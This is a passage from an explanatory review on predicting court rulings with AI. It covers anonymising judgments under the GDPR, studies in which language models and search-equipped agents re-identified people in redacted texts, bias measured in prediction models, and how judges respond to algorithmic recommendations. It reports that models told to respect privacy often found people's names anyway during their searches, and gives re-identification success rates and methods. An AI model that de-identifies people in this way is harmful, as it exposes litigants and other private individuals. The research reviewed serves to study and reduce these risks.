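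The GDPR stops applying only when the data are anonymous. Under its Recital 26, a person is identifiable if someone could single them out by means "reasonably likely to be used", taking account of cost, time and technology. Interpretations differ on how small the remaining risk of re-identification must be. *Guidelines 02/2026* from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, allows a contextual approach. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) summarises this as allowing data to count as anonymous if the real likelihood of re-identification is insignificant. In practice, the recipient must have security measures in place, backed by a contract. Under the stricter reading in *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026), the recital requires clear re-identification to be prevented in every case.

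Both papers are about Google search data, but the difference matters greatly for case texts. On the contextual reading, a redacted collection might be anonymous in a locked research facility but not on a public website. On the stricter reading, hardly any detailed judgment would count as anonymous.

### Why removing names is not enough

Consider an invented judgment about a roofer who broke an ankle at work in March 2023 in a town of 30,000 people. The court has removed his name. Suppose that one resident in 500 is a roofer, that one roofer in 120 has an accident at work in any given month, and that one accident in 20 breaks an ankle. The expected number of people who fit the description is

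30,000 × 1/500 × 1/120 × 1/20 = 0.025

This means about 40 towns of this size would together produce one such person in a typical month. The judgment shows that this town had one, so he is almost certainly the only one. None of the four details identifies him on its own. A stranger still needs a second source that mentions the accident, such as a local newspaper, to find his name. His colleagues can recognise him from the judgment alone, and may learn from it about his debts or his depression.

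It is well known from other kinds of data that a combination of details can identify a person even without a name. According to an often-cited estimate from 2000, postcode, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of Americans. Evert (2025), a computational linguist who works on German judgments, distinguishes this risk from two others. The court may overlook a name, or it may replace a name with something revealing, such as the person's real initials.

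Software has become good at finding names in court decisions. In heise online's *AI anonymization of judgments only makes sense if it surpasses humans*, Evert reports that a specially trained system found about 99% of direct identifiers, such as names and addresses, in local-court judgments on tenancy and traffic law. *Deep text anonymisation for German legal documents* reports that such a model, tested on decisions of higher courts, still found around 99% of direct identifiers in seven of 11 legal fields. It did considerably worse on indirect identifiers, which vary much more from one field to another.

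Even software that catches 99% of identifiers leaves a lot of judgments exposed. If a text contains 30 identifiers and the software has an independent 1% chance of missing each one, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. In practice the errors cluster, because a system tends to recognise a name every time or never. In Evert's example, the system failed to remove the name of a witness called Wiese, which is also the German word for "meadow", throughout the judgment. Evert considers human checkers a weak remedy, since people who trust the software stop looking closely. Evert therefore favours fully automatic redaction in fields where tests have shown that it beats humans.

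### Re-identification tests on court decisions

In 2019 Kerstin Noëlle Vokinger and Urs Jakob Mühlematter tested the anonymity of Swiss rulings by matching details in them with public data from the Federal Office of Public Health. They identified companies and medicines in 84% of appeals by drug companies against official price decisions, as Kettiger (2022) makes clear in *Stand der Anonymisierung von Gerichtsurteilen in der Schweiz*. Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements* made the result sound far broader, reporting that they had collected all 122,218 decisions that the Federal Supreme Court had put online from 2000 to 2018 and had revealed identities in "84% of the judgments" in under an hour. The study is strong evidence that a good official register can undo redaction in a narrow field, but it provides no estimate for private individuals in divorce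 or assault cases.

Deuber and colleagues gave 54 German law students 50 published decisions from ordinary civil and criminal cases, along with internet access and up to 35 minutes for each attempt to uncover masked information. The decisions contained 484 masked items, including the names of people, companies, towns and authorities. The students reported with some confidence that they had uncovered 184 of these, or 38%. The researchers found sources to check 120 of the 184. Of the 294 individual answers they could check, 262 were right.

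These figures don't give a rate for all German judgments, because the researchers picked decisions that covered all the common masking techniques. The confirmed discoveries also included towns and countries, which were over-represented, while private individuals were under-represented. Still, the students were beginners at de-anonymization and had no special tools. An average attempt took 33 minutes, cost about €7 and led to 1.1 confirmed discoveries. Deuber and colleagues argue that this must count as reasonable effort in the legal sense, since otherwise almost any text would be anonymous.

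Much of the information came from details the courts had left in place. More than half of the confirmations relied on a fact that fit only one person or place, such as an athlete's rank at a named tournament. Other courts had sometimes redacted the same case differently, and once a party had put the original decision online. Partial omissions, which mostly left real initials, made up 23% of the items the students could have attacked but 45% of the confirmed discoveries.

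Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, reached a more reassuring result with language models. They ran several models on 7,673 rulings that the Swiss Federal Supreme Court issued in 2019, and the court, which alone knew the real names, checked the plausible guesses. The models identified one person. The researchers concluded that the risk was minimal in the vast majority of cases, and *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) repeated that assessment.

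However, GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, was given only 50 of the rulings and returned refusals instead of names. The two models that found the person were small ones trained on legal text. When the researchers gave GPT-4 press articles about seven cases in which they had already identified the person by hand, mixed with unrelated articles, it identified five of the seven people, though it produced the full name only once. On Wikipedia biographies with the names removed, its five guesses included at least part of the right name 71% of the time. The Swiss result is therefore good evidence that models of 2023 could not name ordinary litigants from memory, but much weaker evidence about a model that can search the news.

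Nyffenegger and colleagues cite at least 18 requests by convicted people in Switzerland, over about a decade, to change their names after being re-identified. The researchers trace these cases to careless media coverage, with no AI involved.

### Newer models with more information

*Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) tested whether models could identify the applicants in 127 court cases from the Text Anonymization Benchmark after human annotators had masked both direct and indirect identifiers. One model filled the gaps with guesses, and a second ranked the 127 possible applicants. The second model's top ten included the right applicant in 28% of cases when it had only the masked text, in 29–37% when the first model could consult court summaries and other related documents, and in 57–61% when those documents also included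 the original judgment. Ten names chosen at random would include the right one 8% of the time.

A second paper, *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025), measured how many masked items a model could restore word for word. A small reasoning model, Qwen3 4B, restored 15% with general background documents and 57% with the originals available. For direct identifiers such as names, the figures were 7% and 82%.

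The original judgments are public, so the models may have seen them in training, which would inflate all these results. The scenario in which the original is available does occur in practice. Deuber and colleagues found it where a lower court had left in what a higher court removed. The two studies suggest that careful masking offers decent protection against a small model as long as no other version of the text is available.

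Recent systems can look for that other version themselves. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested 15 set-ups, including GPT-5.6 Terra and the Chinese model Kimi K3, on 822 invented interviews. Each interview was based on a real person who had discussed their work on Reddit, with direct identifiers removed. With web search, the five best set-ups named the right person in 47–48% of interviews. In six set-ups, the share of names that were correct rose from 18–45% to 89–97% when only those the model marked as high-confidence were counted. Someone using such a tool can therefore tell fairly well which of its answers to trust.

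People who promote their work online are easier to find than most litigants, and career interviews contain different clues from judgments. Wen and Li also had models examine 1,250 real interviews about the use of AI and could verify matches for only 43 of them (3.4%). In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) report finding up to 68% of true matches, with 90% of the proposed matches correct, but their task was to link pseudonymous online profiles rather than identify people in judgments.

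*A.I. helps re-identify anonymized data* (2026) describes one success that did involve a court document. People used AI to identify an American judge from a redacted misconduct decision, but the story was sensational and the pool of candidates was small. None of these studies is a large test of current search-equipped models on pseudonymised judgments about ordinary people. The 2023 finding of a single person in 7,673 rulings is too old to rely on, and 48% is probably too pessimistic.

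### What training a model adds

A published dataset contains the texts themselves, while a trained model contains only numbers, which may still preserve parts of the texts to a degree that depends on the model. The word-count model of Aletras and colleagues could not reproduce a paragraph about anyone. Language models can generate text, and researchers have repeatedly extracted passages of training data from them. These models are more likely to memorise a passage that appears many times in the training data, as happens when news sites, law firms and databases all copy a notorious judgment.

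In Wen and Li's experiment, three open-weight models, which anyone can download, identified the person in 15–28% of the interviews even without searching the web. They had to combine clues in the text with what they had learned in training. Removing a judgment from a website may therefore come too late to protect a litigant, because a model can retain the link between the facts and the name. A model may also get the link wrong and attach a conviction to an innocent person with a similar history.

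Outdated convictions are a related problem. Suppose a court convicts a nurse of theft in 2016, a researcher copies the judgment in 2017, and an appeal court quashes the conviction in 2018. The court can amend its own database, but not the researcher's copy, the copies other teams have downloaded or the models they have trained, all of which still reflect the conviction. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem for search engines in *GC and Others*. It held that when someone asks an operator to remove links to outdated reports of a prosecution, the operator must at least arrange the results to reflect the current legal position. Research datasets rarely have a comparable procedure.

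The nurse's case also affects what the model learns. If the label "guilty" is meant to record the correct legal outcome, the model is learning from a mistake that the appeal court corrected. If it is meant to record what the first court decided, the label is accurate, and deleting the case would hide that trial courts sometimes err. Linking the conviction to the appeal judgment would serve both purposes, provided the nurse's name is removed.

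### Safeguards and what they cost

Courts and researchers can remove more than names. For example, they can replace precise details with broader ones that are still true. If the invented judgment described the roofer as a construction worker who was injured in 2023 in a region of 600,000 people, many more people would fit. Suppose one resident in 20 works in construction, one in ten of those workers has an accident each year, and one in 20 of the accidents again results in a broken ankle. Then 600,000 × 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 150 people would fit, and a stranger could no longer tell which of them went to court. But a model that predicts damages would also lose information, because a roofer and a crane operator earn different wages and face different risks if they return to work.

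Dates are especially hard to remove without losing legally relevant information. *GuardianAgent* (2026) includes an ECtHR passage before and after strong redaction. The original traces an appeal from 1995 to 1997, but in the redacted version each step happens on "a specific date" before "a high court". Many complaints to the ECtHR are that proceedings took too long, and neither a person nor a machine can judge those from such a text. Replacing the dates with the number of days between events would keep what matters for the legal question, although an unusual sequence of intervals could still identify a case.

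Some information can be removed with little effect on a model's predictions. In their deconfounding experiment, Santosh and colleagues made a model disregard the country accused, and its macro-F1 hardly changed. They left the text intact, so this is only indirect evidence about redaction. Names should matter even less, since a model that relies on them has learned something useless or unfair. Gender, age and ethnicity are harder to remove, because researchers need them to check whether a model works equally well for different groups. They could keep those details in a separate file that only the people running the check can open.

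Deuber and colleagues recommend that courts stop using real initials, redact a case the same way at every level and have a colleague briefly try to undo the redaction before publication. Nyffenegger and colleagues urge courts to test their decisions regularly with language models. Better software also helps, and an earlier project by members of Nyffenegger's team raised the share of sensitive items found by the Swiss court's tool from 83% to 93%. These measures take staff time, which German courts already lack, and a demanding standard could reduce the number of judgments published.

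Controlled access leaves the texts intact and limits who can use them. Researchers might apply for permission, sign a contract that forbids re-identification and work on a secure server. This fits the contextual reading of the GDPR and is the obvious choice for material as sensitive as child-protection files, but it means fewer people can check the results. Nyffenegger and colleagues withheld their seven solved cases, and Deuber and colleagues did not reveal which 50 decisions they had used. Both choices were right, but no outsider can repeat either test exactly. Access rules also tend to favour universities with lawyers over journalists and small charities. If the judgments remain freely available on the court's own website, restricting access to a copy won't stop a determined searcher, though it does prevent the dataset from becoming a convenient register of names.

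A third measure is to delete or correct cases after publication. A dataset could contain case numbers and a program that fetches the current versions from the court, instead of the texts themselves. Withdrawn judgments would then disappear from new downloads, and anyone who ran the program again would get the corrections. But two teams working a year apart would train and test on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Deleting a case also doesn't change models already trained on it. Retraining a word-count model takes minutes, but retraining a large language model to remove one person's data is so expensive that developers usually filter its output instead.

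Filters that stop a model from naming people protect privacy less than they appear to. In Wen and Li's tests on a selected set of interviews, telling the models to respect privacy cut the share of people they named from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found the name during its search, so anyone with access to the search record could read it.

Synthetic cases, which a person or a language model invents, are useful for testing whether software runs and for teaching students, but they can still identify people if they are based on real lives. Human readers could not distinguish Wen and Li's synthetic interviews from real ones, but because the interviews were based on real lives, the best models still named the right person almost half the time. Cases invented from nothing carry no such risk. But no court has ruled on them, so a model trained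 on them can only learn their author's predictions of what a court would do.

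## Do the predictions treat some groups of people worse than others?

Researchers who compare a model's results by gender, age or region often find that it is less accurate for one group than for another, or makes more errors of a particular kind. The gaps are large for some groups and absent for others, and they don't always disadvantage the group one would expect. Researchers also test whether changing only a name or another personal detail in a case changes the prediction. The results depend heavily on the task and on how they measure the change in the prediction.

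### How unfairness enters a model

Suppose a court sentences two men for the same kind of road accident. A man registered as an urban resident gets 10 months, and a man registered as rural gets 14. A model that predicts 10 and 14 has made no error, because its labels are the sentences the court gave. The example is invented, but China does register its citizens as urban or rural, and *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that Chinese courts tend to punish rural defendants more harshly. *The Law and NLP* (Mahari, Ash and colleagues, 2023) objects that researchers usually present the task as modelling the "correct" application of law to facts, when the label records only what a judge did.

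Court data also leave out every dispute that never reached a court. According to Mahari and colleagues, low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, with about 92% of their civil legal problems. If a tenant moves out instead of suing, there is no judgment for a model to learn from. If only the poor tenants with the strongest claims sue, the model will learn a success rate that is too high for the next poor tenant. If those who sue have no lawyer and lose because of procedural mistakes, the rate will be too low for a tenant who has a lawyer. Unpublished decisions are often missing too. In Germany, public databases hold only a few per cent of decisions.

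A surname, a district or a way of speaking can still indicate a person's ethnicity after it has been deleted from a text. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports more than four million ratings that 19 language models gave to short texts. Eighteen of the models rated texts as more aggressive when they contained names associated with Black people. All 19 rated the same sentence as less professional and angrier in African American Vernacular English than in standard American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which models produced fairly positive stereotypes of African Americans when the text stated their race, but negative judgments when only the dialect implied it.

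None of those texts were court cases, and when a judge writes the facts section, most traces of how a litigant speaks are hidden. A forecasting tool given the litigant's own account would be more exposed to this kind of bias. Using early documents makes a test of forecasting realistic, but it could therefore also make the bias worse.

Small groups face a different problem, because a model has fewer examples to learn from. The Swiss-Judgment-Prediction dataset contains about 50,000 decisions in German and 31,000 in French, but only 4,000 in Italian. Most recent models also start from a language model trained on general text, and *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction* (Santosh, Elganayni and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that its system inherits any biases from that earlier training.

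Simple word counts show some of these patterns. In *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments*, Wehnert, Ertas and De Luca (2025) searched the Swiss training data for potentially loaded words about people. The court had dismissed 76% of all the cases, but 80% of the occurrences of the French word for "victim" were in dismissed cases, compared with 56% for the German word for "housewife". A model can learn such associations, but they are weak evidence of prejudice, because housewives may bring different kinds of claims from other people and one judgment can contribute the same word many times. The word list, translated from English, also includes ordinary legal vocabulary such as *berechtigt* ("entitled").

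### Equal accuracy and equal false-positive rates

Whether a model is fair depends partly on which errors one counts. Equal accuracy means that the model is right equally often in each group. Equal false-positive rates means that, among people who did not receive the outcome in question, the model wrongly predicted it equally often in each group. The false-positive rate is

false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

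Take an invented model that predicts whether a court will send a defendant to prison, tested on 100 defendants from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Court imposed prison, model predicted prison | 40 | 72 |
| Court imposed prison, model predicted no prison | 10 | 8 |
| Court did not impose prison, model predicted prison | 10 | 12 |
| Court did not impose prison, model predicted no prison | 40 | 8 |
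| Accuracy | 80/100 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 12/20 = 60% |

The model is equally accurate for both groups. But among defendants the court did not send to prison, the model had predicted prison for 60% of those in Group B, three times the rate in Group A. A defendant who believed such a prediction might accept a harsh plea bargain to avoid a trial that would not have ended in a prison sentence.

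The best-known dispute about algorithms in criminal justice was over whether COMPAS treated Black people worse than white people. COMPAS predicts reoffending, not rulings, using 137 pieces of information from questionnaires and criminal records. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the software mislabelled Black people as high-risk almost twice as often as white people, according to *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022). Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores were about as accurate for both groups and that a high score meant much the same for each. Both sides could be right because they were using different measures.

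The conflict is mathematical. Let *p* be the share of a group that the court sends to prison, *v* the share of the model's "prison" predictions that are correct, and *r* the share of imprisoned defendants for whom the model predicted prison. Then

false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *r*

If *v* and *r* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, the false-positive rates must differ too, unless the model's "prison" predictions are never wrong. Therefore, someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most for a given use.

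Neither measure would show whether the court's 80% imprisonment rate for Group B was too harsh, because both count a prediction as an error only when it differs from the court's ruling.

### Measured gaps between real groups

FairLex, a set of four legal datasets for testing fairness, includes three that involve predicting rulings. In the ECtHR data, models picked the articles the Court found violated. In the Swiss data they predicted whether the Federal Supreme Court upheld or dismissed an appeal, and in the Chinese data they placed the prison term in one of six bands. Chalkidis and colleagues trained small neural language models and calculated macro-F1, here out of 100, separately for each group. Some of their results were:

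| Cases | Groups | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ECtHR | Against central and eastern European states / other states | 70.2 / 48.7 |
| ECtHR | Female / male applicants | 60.6 / 54.4 |
| ECtHR | Applicants aged 35 or under / over 65 | 46.2 / 56.5 |
| Switzerland | French / German / Italian | 70.6 / 68.2 / 65.2 |
| China | Female / male defendants | 60.1 / 60.3 |
| China | Beijing / Sichuan courts | 66.8 / 56.4 |

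The largest gap is between cases against central and eastern European states and cases against other states. It is about 21 points in one set of results and 17 in another from the same paper. It isn't clear that the gap has much to do with who the applicants are, because the two groups may have brought cases of different difficulty. The outcome that the model handled worst made up 57% of test cases against the other states but only 7% of those against central and eastern European states.

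A shortage of data only partly explains why predictions are worse for some groups. The smallest group had the worst score for only four of the ten characteristics that Chalkidis and colleagues examined. Women made up 8% of the Chinese defendants in the training data, yet the model did as well for them as for men. An earlier study of the same Chinese cases reported severe gender gaps, but it measured the consistency of judgments rather than a model's performance. All these figures are for outcome classification, and gaps in forecasting could be larger or smaller.

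For the Swiss languages, technical choices mattered as much as the data. In the first experiments on that dataset, the Italian score was 57.1 and the French score 70.2, a gap of 13.1 points. In *An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction*, Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis (2022) corrected how the software handled short documents, and the Italian score rose to 68.2. They then trained one model on all three languages and added machine translations of every case into the other two. The scores became 70.3 for German, 72.1 for French and 72.3 for Italian, so Italian, the smallest language, now had the highest score, and no language's score had fallen.

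Pooling cases from different regions also helped. A model trained only on cases from Ticino, the Italian-speaking canton, scored 66.0 on Ticino cases, while the best model trained on all regions scored 70.9. The original 13-point gap was therefore not a fact about Italian-language justice.

Larger language models have not closed the gaps on the ECtHR cases. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on the FairLex version of the data. Four commercial models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, had macro-F1 scores of 46.0 to 60.2 and average group disparities of 5.0 to 6.9 points. Three small Llama models scored 12.3 to 24.8, with disparities of 1.3 to 1.7 points. Mekky and colleagues suggest that better legal reasoning may make models more sensitive to personal characteristics. A simpler explanation is that a model that does badly for everyone has little room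 to do worse for some. At the midpoints of these ranges, the disparity is about 11% of the score for the commercial models and 8% for the small ones, a much smaller relative difference than the one in raw points.

### Changing only the person's identity

Groups differ in the cases they bring, so a gap between them does not show that a model responds to identity. A more direct test is to change one personal detail in a case and leave everything else alone. Hu and colleagues did this with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, producing 177,100 versions of the facts. They varied 65 characteristics, such as the defendant's sex, wealth and household registration, the judge's age, and whether the trial was broadcast. They excluded crimes for which a characteristic was legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in bribery cases. Sixteen language models then proposed a sentence for each version.

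The analysis estimates, in simplified form,

ln(months + 1) = case effect + effect of the changed detail + random error

The case effect accounts for everything the versions of one case have in common, leaving the average influence of the detail. Hu and colleagues tested 96 values of the characteristics for each model. At a significance threshold of 0.1, chance alone would produce about ten positive results, so they counted a model as biased only if it had clearly more than that. At the setting that makes outputs least random, 14 of 15 models did. Changing a detail altered the sentence in more than 15% of cases on average. Where sex or household registration had a significant effect, models generally gave shorter sentences to women and longer ones to rural defendants.

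The main finding is a count of statistically significant effects, not a measure of extra months in prison, and with about a thousand cases per characteristic, even a small effect can be significant. The models also predicted sentences poorly, with an average error of 65 months. Still, the more accurate models showed more bias, as one would expect if they had learned how courts actually sentence. But this cannot fully explain the bias, because the defendant's sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments rarely mention, also affected some models' sentences.

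A newer study found that names had almost no effect. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, gave 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, short invented scenarios from ten fields and measured how often swapping a name or a stated race changed the decision. These swaps changed 2.2% of decisions on average, while trivial changes of wording changed 5%. In criminal justice, the rate for swaps of name or race was close to zero. Changing the prestige of a source, such as replacing a Harvard study with a community-college one, changed 5.8% of decisions across all fields.

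This is reassuring about crude name bias but is little evidence about sentencing. Each model answered only ten criminal-justice scenarios with a changed identity, which makes about 110 answers across all the models, and a yes-or-no answer can't show a sentence rising from 10 months to 14. When Basu and Chakraborty built scenarios from real COMPAS records instead, GPT-5.2 changed its answer more often than the models had on the invented ones.

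Bias also seems to depend on the task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) evaluates a tool that checks whether creditors' filings meet the requirements for winning against a defendant who has not responded. The researchers ran each of 155 cases eight times, using defendants' names typical of four racial groups and two genders. Accuracy never differed by more than 0.76 percentage points. The tool must cite a quotation or a table for each answer, which leaves less room for bias than an open question about what sentence someone will receive.

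Swap tests are also hard to apply to forecasts. If judges give women shorter sentences, an accurate forecast must change when the defendant's sex changes, and a defence lawyer would want to know about that difference. But if the same forecast were shown to a judge to help decide a sentence, the existing difference would be presented as a neutral estimate. Judges may also respond differently to the same score for different defendants. A system can therefore be acceptable for forecasting decisions but not for advising judges, even when its output is the same.

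### Can a model of past rulings expose biased courts?

Supporters of the research reply that if a model reproduces the courts' biases, people can study the model to find them. Mahari and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of judgment prediction, accept this as a possible use. In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) built a model for this purpose from 2,533 criminal cases in a mid-sized American city. It uses the clerks' notes, the charges and details about the defendant to predict what will happen at the next hearing, such as whether the court will set bail or the defendant will plead guilty. Rosen and Culotta want observers to use the model to review past cases, and never to decide live ones.

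When Rosen and Culotta changed the defendant's recorded race, the predicted probabilities moved by 0.0009 on average, or about a tenth of a percentage point. Changing the number of previous cases moved them by 0.0032. Rosen and Culotta conclude that the model relies more on legally relevant facts than on race, but add that they did not compare error rates between groups.

The small figure does not show that the court is unbiased. If the police stop one group more often, its members accumulate more previous cases, and a test that changes race but holds those cases fixed will miss that effect. The written notes may also contain information about race that the test leaves unchanged. Leakage can hide bias as well. If a judge who distrusts a group of witnesses leaves their evidence out of the facts section, the ruling will appear to follow from the facts, and a model will detect no separate effect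 of group membership.

The deeper problem is that nobody knows which cases deserved to succeed. Suppose a tribunal upholds 50% of claims from one group and 42% from another. The share it upholds is

*u* = *m* × *h* + (1 − *m*) × *e*

where *m* is the share of claims that deserve to succeed, *h* the share of deserving claims that the tribunal upholds, and *e* the share of undeserving claims that it upholds by mistake. For the first group, let *m* = 0.5, *h* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.1, which gives 50%. The second group's 42% could arise in two ways:

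- Fewer of its claims are good (*m* = 0.4) and the tribunal treats them the same: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42.
- Its claims are just as good (*m* = 0.5) but the tribunal upholds fewer of the deserving ones (*h* = 0.74): 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.42.

The records contain only *u*, so a model trained on them would predict the same success rates in both situations, even with more data of the same kind.

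Extra information can show whether a gap between two groups comes from the judges. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, the claims before each judge are equally strong on average. If the gap is then wide before some judges and narrow before others, it must come from the judges, although this does not settle which of them are right. Wehnert and colleagues cite such research on whether Indian judges favour defendants of their own gender or religion. Researchers can also compare people who did similar things, and California's Racial Justice Act lets defendants bring such statistics to court. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) evaluates AI assistance in preparing them.

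People can also use a model to choose which files to read. Rosen and Culotta looked at cases where their model had confidently predicted something that did not happen. In one domestic-violence case, it put the probability of an order to stay away from the victim at 99.5%, but the court issued none. According to the clerk's note, nobody had given the court the victim's details. In another case, the defendant had never been brought from jail to the hearing. The model helped to find these failures in how the system protects people, but a person had to read the notes to establish what had gone wrong.

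### Do corrections work?

Adding and translating data worked for the Swiss languages, but it required preparing and training on three times as many documents. Changing how a model learns has produced much less consistent results. Chalkidis and colleagues tried several such methods, including Group DRO, which gives more weight during training to whichever group the model is currently doing worst on. In the ECtHR data, it raised the score for the worse-off group of states from 44.9 to 49.8, and the average score also rose. When applicants were grouped by age, however, it lowered the worst group's score from 46.2 to 44.3.

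Another method, adversarial removal, works like the deconfounding described earlier, but the cue it hides from the model is the group. Applied to Chinese regions, it narrowed the spread of scores from 3.5 points to 2.5. However, it also lowered the average from 59.3 to 53.5 and the worst-off region's score from 56.4 to 50.8, making the model less useful to everyone, including the people the correction was meant to help. No method worked consistently across datasets.

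One could also require stronger evidence before predicting prison for the disadvantaged group. In the invented table, lowering Group B's false-positive rate to 20% means cutting its false positives from 12 to 4. Suppose the stricter threshold also cuts the correct "prison" predictions from 72 to 54. Group B's accuracy then drops to 70%, and 26 defendants who will go to prison receive false reassurance, up from 8. Whether this is an improvement depends on how people use the predictions.

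A similar trade-off appears when a model favours one outcome overall. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) reports that ordinary prompting methods output "guilty" too often, and adds a second agent that argues for the defence. This lowers the rate of false "guilty" outputs, but the researchers found a trade-off between fairness and accuracy as the defence becomes more forceful. They did not compare demographic groups.

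Basu and Chakraborty tested a stricter division of labour for language models, in which the model only fills in a form with the relevant facts and a fixed set of rules makes the decision. The median reduction in flipped decisions across all the swaps they tried was 49%. But GPT-5.2's rate of flipped decisions rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it filled in the form inconsistently. Fixed rules also cannot deal with unforeseen circumstances, which are common in court. Hu and colleagues found fewer significant biases when outputs were more random, but this is not a remedy because the same case then received different sentences more often.

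None of these methods changes the labels. If the courts in the training data punished rural defendants too harshly, a model that is equally accurate for rural and urban defendants will still predict harsher sentences for the rural ones. Legal experts could review the old cases and replace the sentences they consider unjust, but this would be slow, and the experts would disagree. A model trained on their corrections would no longer predict what the court will do, which is what a defendant's lawyer needs to know.

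## What happens when a judge is shown a prediction?

A judge who is shown a biased or inaccurate prediction may start from the predicted number and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring, or trust the software more than the evidence, which they call automation bias. The judge may also follow the prediction to avoid having to give reasons for departing from it, or to avoid blame if the decision turns out badly. If court managers use departures to assess judges, even a judge who thinks a prediction is wrong has a motive to follow it.

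Most of the research on real judges concerns reoffending scores or sentencing guidelines, and its results apply only partly to predictions of rulings. No judge can know yet whether a defendant will reoffend, but a judge may know a case far better than the model predicting the ruling does.

### Anchoring on a number

Suppose a judge who has read the file would impose 10 months, but sees a prediction of 14 before settling on a figure. The judge looks for reasons why 14 is too high, finds one and lowers the figure only to 12. The prediction has lengthened the sentence by two months, even though it contained no new facts about the offence.

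*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists several experiments in which professional judges or jurors showed anchoring on written test cases. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of real sentences under American sentencing guidelines. Officials had sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence, and these mistakes changed the sentences that judges imposed.

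A miscalculation contains no information about the offender, so the number itself must have influenced the judges. However, guidelines have official authority, and some judges may have been obeying them rather than anchoring on them. A figure from a private company's software might have less influence.

### Do judges defer to software?

There is little sign so far that judges defer too much to predictions. In one laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, participants changed their predictions of reoffending in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people who received advice predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone, so they would have done better to follow it more often. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) asked people acting as jurors to choose sentences after reading an opinion attributed either to a human judge or to an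 AI. The participants showed no preference for either source.

The strongest evidence comes from the first randomised trial in real hearings, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges saw a reoffending score in some cases but not in others. When they saw the score, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time, though they might have made the same decisions without it. Judges were no better or worse at telling who would reoffend when they had the score, and this held across gender and race. In Virginia, where courts have used such scores in sentencing for about two decades, the influence of the recommendations shrank over time.

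These tools mostly add up points for age, criminal record and similar facts. Judges may find a written legal analysis, like GPT-5.4's on *Tergek*, harder to dismiss than a score, but none of these experiments tested that.

### The cost of departing from a recommendation

A 2011 change in Kentucky makes it possible to separate the effect of showing judges a prediction from the effect of recommending a decision. Judges could already be told whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high, based on a score that gave points for factors such as a pending case or a missed court date. From June 2011, a new law also recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money. Judges could override this recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

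Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. For defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk, the recommendation alone made judges 30–40% more likely to release them without money bail. The method for calculating the score had not changed, and Albright accounted for judges who had previously ignored the score.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. In the model, a judge requires money bail when

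*p*ⱼ × *c*ⱼ < *p*ₘ × *c*ₘ

where *p*ⱼ is the chance that the defendant cannot pay and stays in jail, and *c*ⱼ is what this costs the judge. On the other side, *p*ₘ is the chance that a defendant released without money bail is rearrested or misses court, and *c*ₘ is the blame the judge would then face. Take invented values of 0.4 and 1 for jail, and 0.2 and 3 for misconduct. Since 0.4 is less than 0.6, the judge requires money. If the judge can point to an official recommendation and the blame falls from 3 to 1.5, the right-hand side drops to 0.3 and the judge releases the defendant. The judge's estimate of the risk is the same in both situations.

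The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because Albright did not measure what judges feared. The recommendation also came from the state legislature, and some judges may have thought they should respect its wishes.

According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the median Kentucky judge still overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. The release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37 percentage points. A recommendation can therefore change a large number of decisions while most judges continue to use their own judgement.

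Which defendants benefit from a risk score depends on when judges override its recommendation. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, examined 383,080 Kentucky bail decisions about male defendants by 563 judges. The judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants at the same risk level. Among low-risk defendants, most of the gap arose because judges in whiter counties followed the new policy more closely. Among moderate-risk defendants, the gap remained even when comparing decisions by the same judge in the same month. Testing a model for group disparity will not reveal this problem, because it arises after the model produces its output.

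Results from Virginia are similar. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports on more than 50,000 convictions there. Recommendations for alternatives such as probation made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug offences, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, but racial bias persisted. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that when Virginia judges departed from the recommendations, Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences.

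### A trial with French family judges

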